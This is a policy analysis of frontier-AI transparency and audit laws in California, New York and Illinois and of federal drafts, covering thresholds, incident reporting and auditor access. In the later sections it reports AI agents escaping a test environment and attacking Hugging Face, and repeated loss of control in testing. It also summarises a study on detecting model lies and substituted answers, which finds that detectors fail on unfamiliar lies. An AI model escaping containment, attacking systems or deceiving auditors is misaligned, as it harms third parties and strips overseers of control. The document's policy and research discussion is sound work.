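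Both laws apply to frontier models, which are broad-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. A laboratory inside a big technology group therefore counts as large even if it has no revenue of its own.

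A company with $20 billion in revenue has no duties under either law if its largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. A company that used 2 × 10^26 operations has the short list of duties if its revenue is $400 million and the long list if its revenue is $600 million.

The table draws on *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final bill, and on the text of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

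| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | A transparency report when releasing a model: web address, a way to make contact, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use | Summaries of the model's risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played; a safety framework, reviewed every year, with any major change published and justified within 30 days |
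| Send to the state | Reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; in New York, a disclosure statement at least every two years, and a fee |
| Keep | The full text of anything blacked out in a published document, for five years | Nothing further |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a developer of either size must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

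The main document in the upper tier is the safety framework, in which a large developer describes how it handles ten subjects, such as deciding when a model poses a catastrophic risk, protecting its weights and responding to incidents. Both laws define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping control. Neither state sets a standard that the framework must meet, but the developer must follow what it has written.

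### The short list

A product announcement would usually contain everything in the basic transparency report. The report doesn't have to include the training compute, any test results, or whether anyone outside the company has examined the model. An official who read 20 of these reports would learn which models handle Portuguese and which produce images, but would have no basis for choosing which developer to audit.

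The report is due only when a developer releases a model. Neither law requires a developer to tell the state that it has passed 10^26 operations, whereas the EU requires notice within two weeks of passing its upper threshold. A small frontier developer could therefore be training its third large model before any state official has heard of the company.

The duty to keep records is narrower still. Developers may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A small developer whose report gives a web address and a release date may have nothing to redact, and so nothing to keep. Large developers will have more. Test results and training logs support their published summaries as receipts support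 a tax return, but neither law sets a period for keeping them.

The state could learn more from incident reports, but the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The two other kinds are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A small laboratory would not have to report the theft of its weights as an incident if the thieves had not yet hurt anyone with them.

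Small developers also appear to face no fine under these laws for ignoring their duties, for example by concealing an incident. New York's main penalty clause names only large frontier developers, and the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes California's penalty in the same way. Even large developers face at most $1 million per violation in California, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the revenue threshold.

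Employees may be the state's best source of information about small developers. California protects staff at frontier developers of any size if they work on the risk of critical incidents and report a serious danger or a breach of the law. New York's act has no such protection, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's comparison of the two laws, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

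### New York's register and fee

From 2027, a company in the upper tier must have a current disclosure statement on file with New York before it builds, releases or runs a frontier model there. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, three contacts, and its main owners. A private company must list everyone who holds at least 5% of it or has done so in the previous five years. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will publish the names of the companies that have filed.

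Rivals and journalists could then spot a missing name, and the ownership list could help the office work out whose revenue to add together. But the statement doesn't have to include revenue or training compute, the two figures that determine whether a company should be on the list. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of the unpaid fee and any other penalty.

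The fee pays for the office. The department will divide the cost of administering the law among the large developers in proportionate shares, though the act doesn't give the formula. As in the trial with environmental auditors, no company chooses or directly pays its own examiner. But the office doesn't have to audit anyone. It may consider additional reporting requirements to improve safety and transparency, and could perhaps use that power to get more information from small developers.

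### How California's bill shrank

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to get outside audits and be able to shut down their models, and created a state agency to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and State Senator Scott Wiener drafted SB 53 to put that approach into law.

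In early July 2025 the new bill had no revenue test, so anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations was a "large developer" with the full set of duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening smaller startups. It also added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

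That version of the bill gave the Attorney General two ways to deal with a poorly drawn threshold. The Attorney General could redefine "large developer" by regulation. The Attorney General also had to alert the legislature after finding that developers with fewer resources, or well behind the leaders, might create substantial catastrophic risk. That alert had to propose a way to manage the risk, but the Attorney General could not use it to move those developers into the upper tier.

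By September 5, the bill had a revenue threshold of $500 million and no longer required audits. The Attorney General could no longer redefine the tier; instead, the Department of Technology would make recommendations in a yearly report. The maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and contractors had lost their whistleblower protection. The July text had also required developers to report any theft of weights, even if no one was harmed. The committee said the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns.

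It is less clear who asked for which change. The San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's staff, who said they could not answer (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, 2025). A spokesman said that the AI company Anthropic had given technical help and that Wiener had talked with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies.

The September bill extended light duties to developers with less revenue and removed heavier duties from those in the middle. In July, a frontier developer with $50 million in revenue would have had no duties once the committee's $100 million test applied. The final law requires it to publish the basic report and to report incidents. A developer with $300 million in revenue went from the full set of duties to the short list.

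Wiener thinks the audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Illinois has since required them by law.

### New York gives up its cost test

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 identified large developers by a threshold of $100 million in training costs. A separate clause covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Distillation takes far less computation than building an equally good model from scratch. The San Francisco Public Press considered this wider coverage an advantage over California's law, because distilled models can be just as risky as the originals.

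The amended act has neither the cost test nor the distillation clause. Morrison Foerster reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the earlier bill would have let state officials read most of the text that developers blacked out. The amended act doesn't give them that right, though the Attorney General could presumably demand the original documents in an investigation.

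A test of $100 million in training costs would have put nearly every frontier developer in the upper tier, because a training run at the compute threshold of 10^26 operations costs about $114 million. That estimate assumes the same chip speed and rental price as the $114,000 estimate for a run at the EU's lower threshold. The revenue test that replaced the cost test puts a developer in the upper tier only after the developer or an affiliate has large revenue.

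With the distillation clause gone, neither state counts a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations as a frontier model, even if it performs nearly as well as the frontier model it imitates. California encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents involving such models.

### A rich laboratory with few sales

Money from investors doesn't count as revenue. Suppose a new laboratory raises $2 billion, spends $150 million of it training a frontier model, and has $20 million in sales. It could publish the model's weights and have to file at most the basic report. It would not have to write a safety framework, publish a risk assessment or say whether it had done one.

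The usual argument for the revenue test is that it protects young companies from paperwork. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the thresholds as a way to cover the largest developers without burdening smaller companies. Jacobs (2025) reported in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that, despite the thresholds, the Chamber of Progress, a lobbying group, warned that SB 53 could persuade young companies to build elsewhere. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz believed the law included thoughtful provisions for startups but could still slow innovation and strengthen the biggest companies.

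These worries would be more serious if the compute threshold were lower. A startup with ten employees and a $5 million budget cannot train a model with 10^26 operations, so the revenue test gives it no extra protection. The companies that do benefit from it can spend more than $100 million on one training run. If the upper tier's duties required five people at $400,000 each, they would cost $2 million a year, less than 2% of the price of that run.

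A better reason to spare lower-revenue developers is that they may have few safety staff. If a laboratory has only four people testing its models, those four would also have to write the framework and the quarterly summaries, and some tests might not get done. Revenue is also a rough guide to how many people use a model, and fewer users means fewer chances for misuse. Revenue is no longer a guide to use if the developer gives the weights away or someone steals them. A reasonable compromise would be to require every frontier developer to publish a short risk assessment, and to require the framework and quarterly summaries only from those with higher revenue.

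The test is also slow to cover companies that grow quickly. A frontier developer that starts selling in February 2027 and takes in $60 million a month will have $660 million in revenue by the end of December, but it won't become a large developer until January 2028, after its model has been in wide use for 11 months. The legislatures could fix this by applying the test to each quarter's revenue, with a threshold of $125 million.

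Companies probably won't hold down their sales to avoid the upper tier. The Spanish firms that stayed below €6 million did so by trimming their reported sales, but an AI company approaching $500 million in revenue would usually lose far more by turning customers away than it would spend on writing a framework.

The lower tier may be nearly empty for now. The San Francisco Public Press named five companies that SB 53 covers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* put the number at about five to eight and included Microsoft. Neither source named a low-revenue company with a very large model. Brookings also stated that no existing model had reached 10^26 operations, although Kumar and Manning had counted two by April 2025. Specialists disagree about who is in the upper tier, so outsiders are unlikely to notice a little-known laboratory that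 belongs in the lower one.

The tier for developers with little revenue should grow as computing gets cheaper. If the price of an operation fell by three-quarters, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $30 million, which many more startups could afford. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some will come from companies that are already large, but a growing share could come from companies in the low-revenue tier, which tell the state almost nothing.

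### California's yearly review

The California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature would have to pass a law to change any of them. The first report is due by January 1, 2027, and the department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026. In August, the state's register for the report, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filings.

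The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, gives the department five things to consider:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, matching any federal legal definition where that suits the law's purposes
- comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and government
- whether developers can tell before they train or release a model that the law will cover them
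- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether people other than the developer can verify the answer

The last one matters most for choosing whom to audit, because a regulator cannot examine everyone in a tier without knowing who belongs in it. It often conflicts with the others. The two current measures and two possible alternatives compare roughly as follows.

| Measure | Can the developer know in advance? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders check it? |
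|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Usually, since developers plan large runs | Fairly, once the rules settle what to count | Poorly, without records from chip suppliers or cloud companies |
| Last year's revenue | Yes, from the start of each year | Yes, apart from deciding who is an affiliate | Well for listed companies, poorly for private ones |
| Spending on training | Roughly | Less so, because a developer that owns its chips must put a price on using them | Partly, from cloud bills |
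| Money raised from investors | Yes | Fairly | Often, because companies announce large funding rounds |

None of the four is best on every point, but the department could recommend using two of them together. The statute requires it to define large frontier developers so that the term covers "well-resourced" ones, and does not limit resources to revenue. A laboratory with $2 billion in the bank is well-resourced in the ordinary sense. The department could propose that a frontier developer count as large if it had more than $500 million in revenue or had raised more than a similar sum. This would close most of the gap, and outsiders could often check the amount raised more easily than a private company's revenue.

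A short filing would improve verification more than any new definition. Every frontier developer could report its revenue and its largest model's training compute to the state in broad bands. Officials could check those figures against tax returns and cloud bills, and it would be easier to prove that a reported band is false than that a vague statement is. The review covers only definitions, so the legislature would have to add this duty itself.

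### What the first year produced

SB 53's most visible results are the frameworks that developers publish. According to Mondaq, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, designed to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The New York Legislature acknowledged in its act that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them provided consistent and sufficient information. SB 53's main contribution is therefore to make these promises binding, because a large developer in California must now follow its framework and may not mislead the public about whether it does.

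John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), called mandatory transparency the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Bateman and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026), also saw SB 53 as a first step, one that should produce evidence for later policy. In their view, California still has to work out which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. One of the Carnegie authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives those reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

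The public doesn't yet know how many incidents developers have reported. The Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of these reports, with the companies' names removed, starting January 1, 2027. The Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees.

California's largest enforcement action of the year followed an incident in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

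California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, although an unfair competition claim can rest on breaches of other laws. Under these older laws, the state can ask a court to impose penalties and order changes to how OpenAI tests its models. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

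SB 53's incident reports might not have revealed the problem. Nothing in the complaint's account of the attack suggests anyone was physically hurt, so it would not have counted as a loss of control under the law. It might still have been reportable if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk, but that is harder to establish within 15 days. This weakness comes from what developers have to report rather than who is covered, since OpenAI belongs to the upper tier on any reading of the thresholds.

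The state also had trouble getting records once it had chosen whom to investigate. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The complaint says OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this account. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson said the company had worked constructively with the office and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found.

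If developers had been required to log every loss of control, however minor, and keep the log for five years, investigators would have had a specific document to demand. If large developers also had to file the yearly total, the state could test OpenAI's defence. Without figures from other developers, state officials cannot tell whether eighty incidents is typical of a laboratory that runs thousands of experiments or several times what its rivals see.

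## Mandatory audits in Illinois and in the federal drafts of 2026

Illinois has adopted the kind of outside audit that California's legislators removed from SB 53. On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the first state law to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, but the Illinois senate approved the bill 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

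The law uses California's definitions, so the audit duty applies only to developers above both the compute and revenue thresholds. Most of the other duties match New York's, including the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and the yearly fee. SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later. For a company that enters the upper tier after that, the audit duty starts 90 days after it qualifies.

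### Hiring the auditor

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have developed such standards over decades, but AI safety auditors have few comparable ones.

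These rules would stop a developer from hiring a firm that owns its shares, or from promising a bonus for a clean report. They do less to counter an auditor's wish to keep its client. Estimates put the number of large frontier developers at about five to eight, so an auditor that loses one loses a large part of its possible business. The state doesn't license auditors, approve the developer's choice or require a change of auditor after some years. The act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm could sell a developer safety advice and then audit the results.

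Illinois could instead pay auditors from a common pool, as in the trial with environmental auditors. The state will already charge every large developer a share of the cost of administering the law. It could collect the auditors' fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

### What the auditor sees and reports

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full text of anything it published with redactions. It may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the premises and limiting notes and copies. The act doesn't mention staff interviews or model tests. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but a developer could respond that the duty covers only "materials" and that interviews and tests don't qualify.

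The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviation, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has put senior people in charge of compliance and given them real authority. The report must list the people who carried out the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kind of information they reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it.

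The Illinois General Assembly limited the audit to one section of the act, which covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Incident reporting is in a different section, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident to the state. The auditor will still see how the developer says it handles incidents, because the framework has to describe that.

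The auditor also does not have to judge whether the framework is good. Suppose one developer promises to test once a year whether its model can help with biological weapons, and does so, while another promises weekly tests and runs them every ten days. The second developer tests far more often, but only its auditor has a deviation to report. Developers may respond by promising less. The assessment of internal controls could partly make up for this, since an auditor can describe a weak safety team even if the framework never promised a strong one.

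### The full report and the redacted copy

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer decides what to redact, on the same grounds as in California and New York.

The developer must keep the full report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". Levi and colleagues read this as the life of the model plus five years. The wording could also mean as long as any frontier model is deployed, so a company that always has one deployed could never discard a report. On either reading, the duty covers only the report. The act sets no period for keeping the auditor's notes or the test logs behind the findings, so an investigator who reopened an audit four years later might have the conclusions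 but no way to check them.

No state body has an explicit right to the full report. The act lets the Attorney General and the emergency agency request access to it, but only "with redactions", which adds little to the copy they already hold. Another clause exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them. The legislators evidently expected that it might, but the act doesn't specify how.

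The Attorney General could presumably demand the full report in an investigation or lawsuit, but California's dispute with OpenAI over subpoenas suggests that this could be slow. An official would also need some reason to start, and that reason may be in the redacted text. If an auditor finds that a developer left its model weights poorly protected, the developer can plausibly redact the whole passage on cybersecurity grounds. The state will then learn only that the report contains a redacted passage about cybersecurity.

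Developers have a fair reason not to send such passages to a state office, where a hacker might find several companies' weaknesses in one place. But the act already lets developers require auditors to read sensitive material on the premises, and officials could read the full report the same way, without taking a copy.

A bad report has no automatic consequence. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework, skipping the audit or failing to publish the results. The maximum penalties match New York's. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who does poor work.

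### Auditing everyone above the threshold

Under SB 315, the state does not choose which developers are audited. The law requires an annual audit of every large frontier developer but not of smaller ones, so whether a developer must be audited depends only on the thresholds.

Mandatory yearly audits are a sensible rule for the handful of companies at the top. A developer can't escape scrutiny by filing reassuring paperwork, or complain that officials singled it out for political reasons. Auditors can also check each year whether the company fixed what the last report criticised.

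Under the act, officials cannot order an audit of a frontier developer below the threshold, such as one with $300 million in revenue, even if an employee warns the state that the company has lost control of a model or the company itself reports a serious incident. A large developer gets the same audit whether its year was uneventful or its agents attacked another company.

Choosing targets by risk would correct both faults, but it would mean smaller teams for audits of large developers. Suppose there are eight large developers and each audit takes six specialists three months. Together the audits take 144 person-months, or a full year's work for 12 specialists. With five people on each team, they would take 120. The remaining 24 person-months would be enough for two smaller audits of other developers, each with three people for four months. Illinois would still need to decide which developers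 those should be, and the short list of duties gives it almost no information about smaller ones. A power to order audits would therefore be most useful after an incident or a complaint, unless the state also required a more informative filing.

Auditing every developer in the tier will also become harder as the tier grows. Forecasters expect many more models above 10^26 operations within a few years, but the number of companies should grow more slowly because one developer can release several models. At 40 companies, the same six-person audits would need 60 specialists all year, a noticeable share of the few hundred who now do this work.

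Even a universal audit involves selection, because no team can read everything in a large laboratory. The auditor must decide which promises to test and which models and logs to examine. SB 315 leaves those decisions to the auditor, within whatever budget the developer agrees to, and requires only that the report describe the methods.

### How much access an audit needs

METR carried out the only outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the investigation's limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

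Auditors generally want more access to a model than companies want to give. Goyal and colleagues tested how much the extra access helps, and whether more data or computing power can replace it. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors on three tasks. For each task, they varied the probe's access to the model's internal workings, the number of queries or transcripts it had, and its size, which stood in for computing power.

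At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels provided the numerical scores behind the answer, and then the hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers ran each combination of resources 64 times with different random starting points.

The first task was to measure unfairness. If a hiring model recommends 60% of men and 45% of women, its fairness gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with known gaps and used the probe to estimate each gap with 4 to 100 queries. Making the probe larger reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was reasonably large. Giving the probe access to the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense, because the gap is a difference between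 average outputs, which anyone with enough outputs can measure.

The second task was to catch a developer that cheats by answering an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. This experiment used 1,500 small models and measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A probe given only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, however many queries it had. Adding the raw score behind the answer raised the result by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Going beyond about 100 queries per model made little difference.

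In the third task, the probe had to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had been told either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple factual statements. The average results show to what extent data can replace access.

| What the probe could see | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
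| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored slightly higher than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer. Each deeper layer raised the score by at most 0.01, and making the probe 25 times as large raised it by at most 0.035. The value of access also varied between models. The probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma from the reply text alone, but only 0.78 on Mistral's model, so a rule based on tests of one model might give auditors of another too little access.

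The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training, such as a model pretending not to know something when the user had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for two of the models scored 0.49 and 0.47, about the same as guessing. Extra training data often lowered scores on unfamiliar lies, probably because the probe learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. An auditor therefore can't assume that a detector that scores 0.98 in the laboratory will catch a frontier model deceiving its developer.

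Some of the figures may also overstate how well the probes work. The study's charts of the trade-offs show the best of the 64 runs, but a real auditor won't know which of its attempts is best. Two of the three tasks used tiny models trained on artificial data, and the lies in the third came from a benchmark. Goyal and colleagues also did not test access to documents, logs or staff, which will probably matter more in an Illinois audit than access to hidden layers.

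Still, the study points to a gap in SB 315. The act doesn't guarantee auditors the queries and computing power that they need, along with documents, to repeat a developer's safety tests. A developer could hand over every relevant file but allow only 100 queries. Its rules against copying could also stop an auditor from collecting thousands of transcripts and training a detector on them, unless the developer provides the computers. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and compute together for each purpose of an audit. A company could then offer more queries instead of access to the model's internals in a fairness audit, but more queries can't replace that access when an auditor has to rule out substituted answers.

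### Five federal drafts

The federal reporting plan that Trump rescinded in 2025 contained no audits. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. The Illinois audit duty begins a year after that deadline.

Congress had also received several proposals for outside checks, none of which had become law by December 4.

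| Proposal | Who is covered | Who checks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Independent verifiers | Discussion draft from June, which its sponsors split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Three tiers of frontier developers, by revenue and AI spending | Private auditors for the middle tier; licensed verifiers as well for the top tier | In committee as H.R. 9925, with a revised version in circulation |
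| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | A federal regulator, which must approve a model before release | New Senate proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers of advanced models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Discussion draft |

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft bill for the U.S. House of Representatives. Hendrix (2026) writes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that its rules for large developers appear to draw on the state laws. The draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws on how companies develop AI models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that blocking so many state laws would make it do more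 harm than good.

The sponsors divided up the 269-page draft because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23.

Trahan later revised the bill. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the original as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then control both chambers under a Republican president. In *Priorities And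 Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier safety rules but considers the scope and timing uncertain.

The July text would have replaced SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office named the Illinois law, along with California's and New York's, as a target of the clause overriding state rules. Under the revised approach, Illinois could keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal rules. SB 315 also allows developers to follow a federal law instead once the state's emergency agency has found it equivalent. To qualify, the federal law would have to require audits at least as strict as those in Illinois.

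### Private auditors, licensed verifiers and officials

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, describes its outside checks in the most detail. Developers enter the middle tier if they and their affiliates have had a total of more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related spending over the previous 36 months. The top tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. Developers recalculate these totals every month, so a fast-growing company could move up a tier partway through a calendar year.

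A developer in the middle tier would hire an auditor under rules much like those in Illinois. But the auditor would have access to "records, personnel, systems" as well as materials, so interviews would clearly be allowed. A developer that redacted a published report would have to send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. On a plain reading, this includes the audit report, but under another clause the Under Secretary would get only a redacted copy on request.

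Companies in the top tier would also hire a licensed verifier to assess both whether they follow their own framework and whether their precautions are adequate. The bill defines precautions as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would therefore have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic, which is a harder and more political judgement than whether a company follows its framework.

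The verifier would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the report before the government saw it. The report would have to describe any limits on the verifier's access. Officials could demand the full text and supporting materials, which both the developer and the verifier would have to keep for at least five years. These clauses would fill most of the gaps in the Illinois rules on records.

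The developer would still choose and pay the verifier. But the government could revoke a verifier's licence for approving inadequate precautions, which gives verifiers a reason to risk annoying a client. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. That protection may persuade more firms to become verifiers, but it would make losing the licence almost the only penalty for careless work.

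The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a top-tier developer at any time, for instance after a serious incident. The House bill counts any theft of a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control of a frontier model, as a serious incident, even if nobody is hurt. This power comes closer to choosing whom to audit by risk than anything in the Illinois law, but it covers only the top tier, so an incident at a company with $4 billion in revenue over three years would not permit the same order.

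The two newest proposals rely more on government officials. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a developer released an advanced model, according to Hashim and colleagues. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democratic representatives and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies. Under both proposals, the inspectors would not depend on developers for their next contract. But the government would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies and private auditors. An evaluator who spends years in one company's offices may also come to see its problems the way its staff do.

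Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico published on October 16. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. No member of Congress had introduced it by early December. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stronger rules, including independent evaluators with "employee-like access" and government power to block unsafe models, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

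### Spending instead of revenue or compute

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has objected that a compute threshold of 10^25 operations would cover start-ups. The objection is reasonable, since a training run of that size costs about $11 million at the rental prices used earlier, which many young companies can raise. The FRONTIER Act's July text addresses this with two higher thresholds. Its lowest tier starts at 10^26 operations, where a run costs more than $100 million, and its audits start only at $1 billion in spending, enough for almost nine such runs.

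Anthropic's draft also uses spending, but as an alternative to revenue: a developer counts as large if its research spending exceeds $1 billion, even if it sells little. The difference between "and" and "or" matters for companies with more investors than customers. Here is how three invented frontier developers would fare:

- A new laboratory spends $1.2 billion in its first year and has $20 million in sales. It would escape audits in Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, whose revenue test it fails. It would count as large under Anthropic's draft.
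- A company has had $300 million in revenue in each of the past three years and has spent $1.5 billion on AI in total. Illinois would not require an audit, but the FRONTIER Act would.
- A retailer with $20 billion in yearly sales has spent $400 million on AI, including one frontier model. Illinois would require an audit because of the retailer's sales, but the FRONTIER Act would not.

A spending test works better in the second and third cases, since the company that has built more AI gets the audit. In the first case, the FRONTIER Act's revenue test defeats the purpose of measuring spending, because a laboratory can develop a very strong model and use it only internally, with no sales. Congress could fix this by dropping the $50 million condition.

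Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for regulating companies instead of individual models. Much of what an auditor examines concerns the company as a whole, such as who can copy the weights, who can stop a release, and how staff respond when a test goes wrong. A laboratory with poor security puts all its models at risk, including one trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the compute threshold. A company could also avoid that threshold by splitting up its training or using a more efficient method, but avoiding research spending would be harder.

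None of the drafts with a spending test relies on spending alone. The FRONTIER Act applies its spending test only once a company has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations. A laboratory could therefore spend $3 billion on dozens of smaller models and have no duties under the Act. Dropping the compute test would cover that laboratory, but it would also cover companies that spend heavily on self-driving cars or advertising software, so legislators would need another way to identify general-purpose models.

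Accountants would also have to decide what counts as AI spending. The House bill includes spending on development, training, security and evaluation, whether a company records it as a yearly expense or a long-term investment, so a company couldn't change its total by reclassifying costs. But the bill counts amounts "paid or incurred" and doesn't specify how to value discounted computing, such as $800 million worth of chips that a cloud company might let a laboratory use for almost nothing.

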